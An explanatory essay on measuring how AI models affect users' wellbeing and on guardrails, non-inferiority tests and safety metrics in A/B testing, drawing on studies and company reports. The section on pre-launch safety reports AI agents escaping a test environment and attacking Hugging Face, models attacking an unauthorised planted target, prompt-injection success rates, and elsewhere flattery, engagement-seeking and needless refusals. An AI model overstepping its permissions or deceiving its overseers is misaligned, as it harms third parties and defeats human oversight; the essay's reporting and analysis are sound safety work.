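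Flattery stayed appealing throughout the three-week sycophancy study described earlier, so a longer test will not necessarily expose every habit that pleases users without helping them. Kirk and colleagues also found that the most engaging version was moderately warm, at +0.5 on their scale. They place the median model released in 2025 at about +0.28. A company that started there and kept testing slightly warmer versions could therefore expect engagement and attachment to rise together for some time.

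The rise in sadness came mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model, and people can miss something that was good for them. The trial also required a conversation every weekday, so it couldn't measure whether anyone would have returned by choice.

The researchers randomly assigned topics too. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed British politics (−0.06 standard deviations, interval −0.11 to −0.01). To check whether the emotional conversations did harm or just failed to help, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people who had used the AI only once. The politics group was better off than the single-session group, while the emotional group was no different from it. This comparison is only suggestive, because people were not randomly assigned to the month-long or single-session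 study.

### Two weeks without an assistant

The trials so far compare one chatbot with another. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers surveyed both groups throughout. Most participants (84.4%) used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, not company.

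Participants who gave up AI for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among those who answered a follow-up survey. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues instead of using an assistant. Time spent working did not change significantly.

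This is the best evidence that ordinary, useful assistance can have a social downside. Someone who gets a good recipe from ChatGPT instead of calling their mother has completed their task, will probably return and would give a thumbs up, but none of those metrics measures the lost contact. The effect is small, though, and Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in emotional state or broader wellbeing.

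The trial has other weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, which could have affected their answers. About 26% of the one-day group, who stood to earn a $5.71 bonus, dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, who stood to earn $80. Adjusting for the uneven dropout gave similar results, but it can't rule out differences that the researchers didn't measure. Everyone in the study had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which excludes the people who value it most and perhaps those who depend on it most.

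Other trials have found benefits from using a chatbot. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), researchers randomly gave some students access to Flourish, the app that never tried to stop people leaving. Loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, but faster among students with the app, who also reported more positive emotions than the control group. These results are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues, because the apps have different purposes and a chatbot can either add to a person's social life or replace part of it.

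What the chatbot replaces may matter as much as how it behaves. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites a study in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another study, texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. Kleinberg and colleagues use W for the value of what the user gives up. W is small if an hour with an assistant replaces an hour of television and much larger if it replaces dinner with a friend, but the company's usage figures rise by an hour either way.

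### What heavy use predicts

The most widely cited finding on heavy use comes from a trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. Participants chose how long to use it beyond the minimum, so the finding on heavy use is a correlation.

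Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the study lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialised less. The analysis controlled for how lonely people were at the start, but not for everything that happened to them afterwards. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all helped or harmed people.

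Even the comparison between voice and text is less clear than the random assignment suggests. People who used voice were slightly less lonely than those who used text, but only after the researchers adjusted for daily use. The voices also changed daily use, from 4.4 minutes with text to 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the expressive one, so comparing people with equal use no longer compares the randomly assigned groups. Messages per active user can mislead for the same reason. The voices did cause the increase in time, and a team choosing by time spent would have picked the expressive voice.

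Zhao and colleagues offer a partial check on the correlation. If each additional hour with an assistant made people lonelier, giving it up should have helped heavy users most. The effect of giving it up didn't vary with daily use, but people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more. How long people have used an assistant may matter more than how many hours a day they use it, but the researchers didn't randomise either.

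A study of AI companions found a similar association over a longer period. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Continued use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing. The study can't establish which came first, and nearly two-thirds of the users did not return for the second survey, although the researchers applied a statistical correction for this.

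### Putting wellbeing into an A/B test

A company could survey random samples of both groups before a test and again some weeks later, using established questions about loneliness or mood. The main difficulty is the number of responses needed. Giving up assistants altogether changed loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, and two versions of the same assistant will usually differ by much less. If the difference were a tenth as large, or 0.01 standard deviations, the company would need 160,000 completed surveys in each group, based on the earlier formula for the smallest detectable change, 4σ/√n. At a 2% response rate, it would have to send 8 million invitations per group.

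Surveying the same people before and after the test reduces the required sample. If their two answers have a correlation of r, adjusting for the first answer multiplies the sample by 1 − r². With r at 0.8, 160,000 falls to about 58,000. However, people can drop out between the surveys, and the version they used may influence who does.

Time away from the product is closer to what Zhao and colleagues studied. A company can see from its logs when someone stops using its assistant, but not whether they are with friends or using a rival, so it would have to ask them. Participants in the Zhao trial reported each day how many people they had interacted with and how long they had spent socialising. People's reports about technology use are less dependable. Two weeks after the trial, the group that had given up AI for longer reported less use than the other group, but ChatGPT records from the 326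 participants who shared them showed no significant difference. Checking such reports is also intrusive. The researchers' extension inspected each participant's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which volunteers in a paid study accepted but ordinary customers might not.

Signs of dependence can come from surveys, such as a question about sadness when a conversation ends, or from the conversations themselves. OpenAI has looked for signs in conversations, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after GPT-5's release it estimated that 0.15% of users showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT", which would be 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. Because this outcome is so rare, a test would need about 1.1 million users in each group to detect a 10% relative increase, from 0.15% to 0.165%.

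An average can hide a small group of users who are strongly attached to the assistant. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. A team should therefore look at how many people show strong signs of attachment, as well as the average level. With automated classification, employees don't need to read anyone's messages, but the company is still inferring its users' state of mind, often when they haven't asked it to. A classifier can also misclassify a joking pet name as a sign of attachment.

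The company could detect slow effects on wellbeing by also surveying the long-run comparison groups described earlier. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, participants who had given up AI for two weeks felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the other group, but only at the follow-up. However, if both versions of an assistant replace the same conversations with friends, both groups will become lonelier and the test will show no difference. Measuring that harm requires a group that stops using the assistant, and a company can't reasonably cut off customers at random. It could instead pay volunteers to take a break, as the researchers did.

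### Who decides what counts as better off

Each of these measures depends on a judgment about what makes a good life. A company that includes loneliness in its OEC has decided that a student loses something important if she finishes her thesis with an assistant's help but sees slightly less of her classmates, and she may disagree. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues for making long-term wellbeing a training goal, but concedes that heavy-handed guidance can provoke resistance and that an assistant could become paternalistic.

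The team could avoid some of this by letting users judge their own use. It could ask people in both groups, "Over the past month, did you use the assistant more than you wanted to, less, or about the right amount?" A version that raised use while more people answered "more than I wanted" would fit the moreish row of the table. The team doesn't need a theory of wellbeing to ask this question, and can use it for coding as well as companionship.

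Judging an assistant by users' own wishes has a weakness, though, because the assistant can change those wishes. Kirk and colleagues found that people who had spent a month with relationship-seeking AI were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The team could ask people before the test how much they want to use an assistant, so that the new version couldn't have influenced their answers. But people can also change their minds for good reasons, such as discovering a use they had not imagined, and a team relying on the earlier answers would count that as a failure.

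*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) proposes that companies separate the teams responsible for engagement from those that control training and evaluation, and submit their methods to independent review. A company that puts engagement ahead of outcomes that matter to users would have to document its reasons. Reviewers would still have to choose a definition of wellbeing, but they would have less to gain from choosing one that rises with usage.

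### Promises and targets

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published commitments on engagement. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the "No other objectives" section of its rules commits the company to optimising responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. Anthropic says Claude should not encourage excessive engagement or reliance when this isn't in the person's genuine interest. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion.

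OpenAI has also had a growth target. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Nick Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees and said the newer, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Four employees with access to the company's internal messages described it to the newspaper.

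The target doesn't by itself break the commitment. The additional daily users might be people who had never tried ChatGPT, or weekly users who had found a good reason to open it every day. OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". But a count of daily users can't distinguish healthy from unhealthy engagement, and the deadline was less than three months away, too soon to learn much about lasting benefit. When a warmer version raises daily use and a more restrained one doesn't, staff can cite the increase to support the warmer version, but have only the principle in the commitment to support the restrained one. Reporting a measure of unwanted use beside daily users would give them data to support the restrained version too.

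OpenAI has made at least one change that should reduce use if it works. Since August 2025, ChatGPT has reminded people to take a break during long sessions. The pop-up in OpenAI's announcement had two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful".

### Laws on dependence

Some governments now require such reminders. California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The law also lets people sue if a violation injures them. The bill as introduced would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from encouraging more use, but legislators dropped that provision.

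China's rules on human-like AI services came into force in July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 prohibited providers from making dependence a design goal and required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. It also barred emotional companionship services from obstructing users who want to leave, which seems to cover many of the replies that De Freitas and colleagues collected.

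A legally required reminder that persuades people to stop will reduce messages and time spent. A team that uses either metric as its OEC will therefore see the reminder as a failure, and will have a reason to prefer whichever wording people ignore most.

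## When has a guardrail been met?

A company that leaves loneliness or unwanted use out of its OEC can still make it a guardrail. It then has to decide what test result counts as passing. Shipping whenever the test finds no statistically significant harm is risky, because a test with too few users can miss harm.

### Significant loss and tolerable loss

Suppose a team will accept a loss of up to 0.5% in the number of tasks each user completes. It tries version A on a small group of users and version B on a much larger one. Both appear to lower the number by 0.2%:

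| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated change | −0.2% | −0.2% |
| 95% margin of error | ±0.4 | ±0.1 |
| Range | −0.6% to +0.2% | −0.3% to −0.1% |
| Significant loss? | No | Yes |
| Can the team rule out a loss above 0.5%? | No | Yes |

If the team blocked only statistically significant losses, it would ship version A and stop version B, even though B's loss is almost certainly within the team's tolerance and A's could exceed it.

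A non-inferiority test gets these two cases right by reversing the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the new version is worse by at least the tolerated margin, M, and the version passes only if the data contradict that assumption. If d is the estimated change and SE is its standard error, the version passes at the 5% level when

d − 1.645 × SE > −M.

Version A has a standard error of about 0.2, so the left side is about −0.54 and A fails. For version B the left side is −0.28, so B passes. The team needs more users to find out whether version A is harmful, because failing the test doesn't show that it is. For a metric that should stay low, such as delay, the signs are reversed.

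The choice of test also changes what a careless team can get away with. Suppose a new version truly lowers completed tasks by 1%, twice the tolerated loss. Its chance of getting through depends on the size of the experiment:

| Standard error | Passes if no significant loss appears | Passes the non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (small experiment) | 87% | 3% |
| 1% | 74% | 2% |
| 0.25% (large experiment) | 1% | Under 0.1% |

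If a guardrail is met whenever an experiment finds no statistically significant harm, the easiest way to pass is to run a small experiment. A non-inferiority test gives a team that wants to ship a reason to collect enough data, because even a harmless version is likely to fail the test in a small experiment.

### Choosing the margin

Non-inferiority tests are common in medicine, where a new drug that works slightly less well than the old one may still be worth having if it is safer or has fewer side effects. *Imbalanced Randomization in Clinical Trials* (2018) explains that researchers fix the margin in advance, using historical data and physicians' experience. A product team should also fix its margin in advance, because someone who has already seen a 0.6% loss could find reasons to set the margin at 0.7%.

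The margin can be absolute or relative, and the choice matters when a metric starts low. If half of users return each week, a relative loss of 2% is one percentage point. If 1% of conversations end in a complaint, a relative increase of 2% is only 0.02 percentage points, and a test would need a very large number of users to rule it out.

A smaller margin, M, needs a larger experiment. To give a harmless version an 80% chance of passing, the standard error must be no more than about M/2.5. In the example at the start, where users sent an average of 20 messages a week with a standard deviation of 40, a margin of 1% requires about 500,000 users in each group, and a margin of 0.5% requires about 2 million. If a team widens the margin because it has too few users, it accepts more harm for a reason unrelated to how that harm affects users.

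Those figures assume that the new version does no harm. If it truly lowers the metric by 0.2%, a loss the team has said it can accept, it will pass the 2-million-user test only 44% of the time. To restore the 80% chance, the team would need about 5.5 million users in each group, because the true effect is closer to the margin.

Small losses also add up over successive releases. Eight versions that each lower completed tasks by 0.2% will together lower them by about 1.6%, even if each passes the guardrail. A team that wanted to limit the total to 1% could cut the margin to 0.125%, but that would take sixteen times as many users as a margin of 0.5%. A long-run comparison group, described earlier, is a more practical way to check the total.

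### The effect of many guardrails

An assistant may have guardrails for return visits, complaints, delay, cost and several kinds of bad answer. Each additional guardrail makes a good version more likely to fail by chance. If the metrics are independent, ten tests for harm at the 5% level will flag a harmless version at least once 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The risk also grows with non-inferiority tests, because a version must pass all of them. If a harmless version has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it will pass all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

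The Bonferroni correction, the usual correction for multiple tests, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten tests for harm, each at the 0.5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 5%. But each test then needs stronger evidence to detect a real harm.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, the Spotify paper mentioned earlier, shows that non-inferiority tests don't need this correction. A version that breaches one margin can ship only if it passes that metric's test by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time, and further guardrails only make it harder to ship. The team does need to correct the power, which is the chance that each test succeeds when it should. If the team accepts a 20% risk of missing a good version and has G guardrails, each test's risk of wrongly failing should be at most 20%/(G + 1). The extra 1 is for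 the requirement that some success metric improves.

| Guardrails | Chance of a false alarm from harm tests at 5% | Chance of passing all non-inferiority tests at 80% power | Power each test needs | Users needed, relative to 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% | 90% | 1.4 times |
| 5 | 23% | 33% | 96.7% | 2.0 times |
| 10 | 40% | 11% | 98.2% | 2.3 times |

Going from five guardrails to ten takes only about 15% more users if the team plans for it. Without the correction, the chance of passing all of them falls from 33% to 11%.

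Real guardrail metrics are correlated, which reduces the problem. For example, an assistant that takes longer to start an answer usually takes longer to finish it. In Spotify's simulations without a power correction, five independent guardrails all passed 33% of the time, while five almost perfectly correlated ones all passed 77% of the time. A team that applies the full correction to correlated metrics will collect more data than it needs.

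### Spotify's rule for shipping

Spotify combines these tests into one rule. Its experimentation platform recommends shipping a change only if all of the following are true:

1. At least one success metric has significantly improved.
2. Every guardrail has passed its non-inferiority test.
3. No success metric, guardrail or other monitored metric has significantly worsened.
4. No check on the experiment itself has failed, such as the comparison of group sizes.

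Testing for significant harm lets teams monitor important company metrics without choosing a margin for each one. The test will catch a large fall, but finding no significant harm is not evidence that nothing fell. The Spotify paper defends this approach as a compromise between rigour and ease of use, because experimenters often find it hard to choose a margin.

To check the corrections, Spotify's researchers simulated 100,000 experiments on a change that improved all five success metrics and harmed nothing. With independent metrics and no corrections, the change met the rule for shipping only 26% of the time. Correcting the significance levels alone raised that to 32%, and correcting the power as well raised it to 86%. A team that adds guardrails without enlarging its experiments will therefore reject most of its good changes.

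The third condition would block version B, even though it passed its non-inferiority test, because its loss of 0.2% is clearly significant. Spotify's researchers intend this condition to protect against margins that are too generous.

The two tests can conflict only when an experiment is more precise than the margin requires. With a margin of 0.5% and a standard error of 0.2%, a version passes if its estimated change is above −0.17%, but a loss is significant at the 5% level only if the estimate is below −0.33%, so no version can pass with a significant loss. With a standard error of 0.05%, a version passes despite a significant loss if the estimate is between about −0.42% and −0.08%. This can easily happen because all the metrics in an experiment share the same users. If the team recruits enough users for the noisiest metric, the others will be more precise than they need to be.

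Whether the team should block version B depends on why the margin was set at 0.5%. If the team decided that a loss of that size was acceptable given the expected benefit, blocking B for a 0.2% loss contradicts that decision. It also penalises the team for running an experiment large enough to detect so small a loss. But if someone chose 0.5% because a smaller margin would have needed too many users, the significant loss is worth investigating further.

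Teams sometimes leave a metric out of the guardrails because testing it properly would take too many users, then look at it anyway when they decide. The Spotify paper points out that leaving it out does not reduce the risk of a wrong decision. The metric still affects whether they launch, but nobody has calculated how often it will lead them to the wrong choice.

### Veto, review or trade

Suppose a new version raises task success by 2%, but weekly return falls by 0.7%, with a margin of error of 0.1. The team had set a limit of 0.5%, so the version has clearly breached the guardrail. There are three common ways to respond:

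| Approach | Decision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Strict veto | Reject the version | Gives up a large gain because of a small breach |
| Human review | A named person decides | Exceptions can become routine |
| Weighted trade | Ship if the gain is worth more than the loss | A large enough gain can pay for any loss |

For the weighted trade, the team needs an exchange rate between task success and weekly return. If it values one point of return as much as two points of task success, the version scores 2 − (2 × 0.7) = +0.6 and ships. If it values one point of return as much as three points of task success, the version scores −0.1 and doesn't ship. Under the two-point rate, a version that gained 10% in task success and lost 4.9% of weekly return would also ship, which the team may not have intended to allow.

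*AgentX* (2026) describes a system that mixes all three approaches. Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, uses the system's AI agents to propose, program and A/B test changes to its recommendations. Each part of the business has its own guardrails, and a few stability metrics apply everywhere. The system combines several business objectives into a score based on users' lifetime value, so a fall in one indicator does not automatically stop a change. It blocks changes that cause severe deterioration and sends those that cause moderate deterioration to human reviewers, who can approve a change if its benefit is large enough. It uses some metrics only for monitoring.

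Kuaishou's engineers adopted the combined score partly because noise in single metrics was likely to stop good changes. The concern is reasonable, since ten uncorrected tests for harm would stop a good change 40% of the time. But a team can also reduce false alarms by correcting its significance levels or running larger experiments, without letting a gain in one metric offset a loss in another. A combined score can also mislead if its weights are wrong. The engineers report that AgentX increased the time people spent in the app by 0.561% over a three-week deployment. If an assistant's combined score gave time spent a high weight, a team could approve a version that was merely harder to stop using.

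AgentX ends each experiment with a verdict of keep, extend or discard. A verdict like "extend" suits version A because its result was inconclusive. The team should extend the test by adding users, not just days.

Human review is useful when a breach is small or its cause is unclear, but it depends on reviewers being willing to block a launch. OpenAI launched the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. A team can make review stricter by naming who may grant exceptions, requiring a written reason for each one and counting them. If most breaches end in an exception, either the margin is wrong or the team isn't enforcing it.

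A team can reasonably use different approaches for different guardrails. It might accept slightly slower responses in exchange for better answers, review a change that lowers weekly return, and reserve the strict veto for harm that no improvement elsewhere could justify.

### Replacing three models in GitHub Copilot

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a launch that depended heavily on guardrails. Copilot used one model to complete the text at the cursor, another to propose edits nearby, and a third to propose edits further away. A single suggestion could take up to four model calls in a row. Microsoft wanted one model to do all three jobs faster without making the suggestions worse, so it mainly needed to know whether quality had been preserved.

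One of GitHub's quality guardrails for Copilot was accepted and retained characters, the average number of characters that a user accepts and has not undone after 30 seconds or five minutes. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Counting retained characters gives more credit for a useful ten-line function than for a closing bracket.

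The count is itself biased towards longer suggestions. Suppose users accept 100 suggestions of 40 characters and keep 80% of the text, for a total of 3,200 characters. If a new model's suggestions are 60 characters long and users keep only 60%, the total rises to 3,600 even though users delete twice the share of the text. Microsoft also caps each user's total at 35,000 characters, which keeps a few very heavy users from dominating the average.

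The other quality guardrails were the numbers of accepted, dismissed and ignored suggestions, and "recurring engagement", the share of users who accepted a suggestion on at least two days. Most of the experiments lasted at least seven days.

In phase 1, Microsoft merged the two editing models and kept the separate completion model. Compared with the old three-model system, the average time to display a suggestion fell by 6.77%, and the editing models produced 58.93% fewer tokens (word fragments) per response. No guardrail got significantly worse.

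In phase 2, Microsoft replaced the remaining two models with one. In an early attempt, it only removed the completion model, and accepted suggestions fell by 22%. After more training, the new model displayed suggestions faster than the pair it replaced, but users dismissed 12.24% more of them and characters retained after 30 seconds fell by 13.27%. Microsoft then changed how the code editor presented suggestions. In a separate test with the same model, stopping ignored suggestions from reappearing in another form reduced dismissals by 22.40%, although suggestions appeared about 4% more slowly.

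With the changes to the editor, the final phase 2 version cut time to display by 11.00% and dismissals by 10.06% relative to the phase 1 system. It produced 20.98% more tokens per response than the merged editing model alone. The token comparison leaves out the old completion model, so it doesn't show how much total computing costs changed.

The table gives the final results for the quality guardrails. The "worst end" is the least favourable value in the 95% interval:

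| Guardrail | Phase 1 change | Worst end | Phase 2 change | Worst end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestions | −2.6% ± 9.4 | −12.0% | +4.4% ± 7.4 | −3.0% |
| Dismissed suggestions | +16.0% ± 19.1 | +35.1% | −10.1% ± 9.9 | −0.2% |
| Ignored suggestions | +3.4% ± 8.5 | +11.9% | +5.6% ± 6.1 | +11.7% |
| Characters retained at 30 seconds | +2.9% ± 9.1 | −6.1% | −3.3% ± 5.7 | −8.9% |
| Characters retained at 5 minutes | +1.3% ± 9.6 | −8.3% | −2.4% ± 6.0 | −8.4% |
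| Recurring engagement | −2.5% ± 4.3 | −6.8% | +2.9% ± 2.5 | +0.4% |

Phase 1 is a large-scale example of version A. Its data are compatible with no harm, but also with a 35% rise in dismissals or a 12% fall in accepted suggestions. With a margin of 5%, Phase 1 would have failed a non-inferiority test on five of the six guardrails in the table. It would have narrowly passed on characters retained at 30 seconds, because the test is slightly less strict than requiring the worst end of the 95% interval to stay within the margin. Phase 2 would have passed on accepted suggestions, dismissals and recurring engagement, and failed on the other three.

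Microsoft's team requires the absence of significant harm before a launch but doesn't consider it sufficient. It also looks at the direction and width of each interval, and delays deployment if the results are too uncertain to rule out a regression. This is better than relying on significance alone, but deciding case by case how much uncertainty is too much leaves more room for wishful thinking than setting a margin in advance.

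During phase 1, two candidates met all the numerical criteria, including the A/B guardrails, but internal testers found that they made suggestions too often, put code in the wrong place and duplicated existing lines. Microsoft kept working on the model and turned known failures into a set of 19 test cases. The phase 1 model passed all 19, and the phase 2 model passed 18. The team reviewed the remaining failure, a case of duplicated code, and accepted it after judging its impact limited.

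The fall in dismissals in phase 2 is less certain than its p-value of 0.045 suggests. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two versions were the same. The team reported 12 metrics, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below about 0.004. The speed gains meet that standard, but the fall in dismissals and the rise in recurring engagement do not. The correction also doesn't account for the 24 candidates that Microsoft tried across the two phases. Choosing the best of many candidates tends to select those that were lucky in their test, which inflates the reported gains.

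The same correction can be too lenient on harmful results. Before the changes to the editor, the 12.24% rise in dismissals had a p-value of 0.049, so correcting for 12 metrics would also have made that rise non-significant. A team can reasonably demand strong evidence before claiming an improvement, but if it demands equally strong evidence of harm, it will overlook more harm. A non-inferiority test avoids this because it requires evidence that the version is acceptable.

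Microsoft also surveyed about 200 of the most active internal users who had the phase 2 version. Of the 25 who replied, three thought suggestions had improved, 22 noticed no difference and none thought suggestions had got worse. The 25 chose whether to reply, so they were not a random sample. Even if they had been, the true share who thought suggestions had got worse could be as high as 11.3%.

Small experiments were a sensible way to screen 24 candidates, most of which would never ship. Microsoft could then have run a larger experiment on the finalist. Each test used only a small fraction of eligible users, so there may have been room to expand. Microsoft would have needed about ten times as many users to narrow the phase 1 margin of error for accepted suggestions from 9.4 points to 3. A new experiment would also have given an estimate free of the luck that helped the finalist win.

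## Which safety metrics can block a launch?

A team has to settle some safety questions before any user gets the new version, and can leave others to the A/B test. If an assistant talks a user out of seeing a doctor, a rollback won't undo the damage. If it helps someone break into a hospital's computers, it harms people who never took part in the test. A guardrail on dismissed code suggestions can wait for the A/B test, because at worst the new version will irritate programmers for a few weeks.

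### Before the first user

Before giving anyone a new model, the team needs to know what it could help a determined attacker do and whether it stays within set limits when it works alone. An A/B test can't safely measure either. If a company with 800 million weekly users gives the model to 5% of them, 40 million people have it, and a few of them could do great harm without noticeably changing any average.

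Attackers also keep trying, so safety teams measure resistance over repeated attempts. If a model resists 99% of attempts to trick it, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, includes tests in which the security company Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material that the model read while working. Over 15 attempts per scenario, these attacks had an estimated success rate of 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

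In practice, a dangerous-capability threshold blocks a launch only until the company decides that its protections are good enough. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company released Astra in September 2026 with stronger safeguards.

OpenAI can also block a model's release to its own staff. Before employees could use Astra widely as a coding agent, it had to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its authority and reports honestly. The company tightened its rules after its agents got out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review to move from research in sealed environments to use by employees,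 and another before release to the public.

However, passing one of these tests is limited evidence. In one, OpenAI set extremely difficult hacking tasks and planted an easier target that the models had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs, but Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute then built a different simulation, in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions, such as trying to plant code in outside software projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

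### Harmful answers and needless refusals

The A/B test is better suited to ordinary failures, such as harmful answers, needless refusals, flattery and clumsy replies to people in distress. It also measures the product people use, including its filters and standing instructions. OpenAI, by contrast, runs its stored safety tests on the model without the outer safeguards, to check that the model behaves acceptably on its own.

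Harmful answers and needless refusals have to be measured together, because an assistant that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer. Suppose each of two versions receives 10,000 requests on sensitive subjects:

| | Current version | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 500 | 500 |
| Harmful answers | 50 | 25 |
| Legitimate requests | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Needless refusals | 190 | 760 |

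The stricter version halves the number of harmful answers, preventing 25, but it also turns away 570 more people with legitimate questions. That might be a good trade if the harmful answers were instructions for a bomb, but it would be a poor one if most of the refusals went to parents asking which cleaning products are poisonous. A team that tracked only refusals would make the opposite mistake and favour whichever version refused least often.

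According to *CharacterFlywheel*, false refusals are common enough that Meta always asks the people who judge its characters' replies to check for them. But counting refusals is only a rough measure. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training the model to give as much help as the safety rules allow, such as a general explanation without dangerous details, instead of either complying fully or refusing. Graders of such a model must judge how useful the permitted part of the answer was. For Astra, OpenAI charted safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones and reported a Pareto improvement over earlier models, meaning it gained on at least one measure without losing on the other.

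A sycophancy metric also needs a counterpart that measures the opposite failure. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A team that measured only sycophancy would have missed that increase.

### How many users a rare harm needs

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates could change significantly.

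The earlier formula for the smallest detectable change, 4σ/√n, shows how large a test these rates require. For a rare yes-or-no event with rate p, σ is about √p. To detect a relative rise of r with 80% power, each group therefore needs about

n = 16p / (rp)² = 16 / (r²p) users.

With p at 0.0007 and r at 0.2, the test needs about 570,000 users per group. With only 10,000 per group, the control group would average 7 affected users, and the treatment group would average 8.4 if the new version raised the rate by 20%. The difference would be statistically significant about 6% of the time, barely more often than if nothing had changed. Even if the new version doubled the rate, the test would fail to detect the increase about two times in three.

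Finding no cases is not very reassuring either. If none of n users suffers a particular harm, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. With 10,000 users, that is 0.03%, or 240,000 people a week in a service with 800 million users.

The 0.07% also counts people who may be unwell, whether or not ChatGPT answered them badly. If one in ten of them received a bad answer, the share of users who received one would be 0.007%, and detecting a 20% rise in that share would require 5.7 million users per group.

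Detection errors make this harder. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Out of a million users, it flags 630 of the 700 real cases and about 1,000 other people. A 20% rise in real cases raises the number of flags by only 8%, and the A/B test needs about 1.6 million users per group. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

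### Testing the hard cases directly

A company can avoid most of this arithmetic by testing both versions on the same stored conversations in which a person is already in distress. The table shows what it takes to detect a 20% relative rise in each case. The failure rates in the last three rows are assumptions.

| What the team counts | Starting rate | Needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 570,000 users |
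| Users with explicit signs of suicidal planning | 0.15% | 270,000 users |
| Users in distress who get a bad answer | 0.007% | 5.7 million users |
| Bad answers in a test set of typical distressed conversations | 10% | 3,600 conversations |
| Bad answers in a test set of especially hard ones | 50% | 400 conversations |

OpenAI uses the last approach. It selects conversations that are likely to draw out a bad answer, so that its models do not score near 100% and improvements remain visible. The cost is that the scores don't show how often failures happen in ordinary use. The October 2025 results allow a comparison between the hard tests, graded automatically, and OpenAI's estimates from live traffic:

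| Subject | Failures in hard test, previous GPT-5 | Failures, updated GPT-5 | Fall in hard test | Estimated fall in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 3% | 94% | About 80% |

All three hard tests got the direction right, but two overstated the improvement. OpenAI doesn't present the live figures as A/B results, so other changes made during the same period may have contributed to them. The definition of a bad answer is also uncertain, since clinicians who rated the same replies agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

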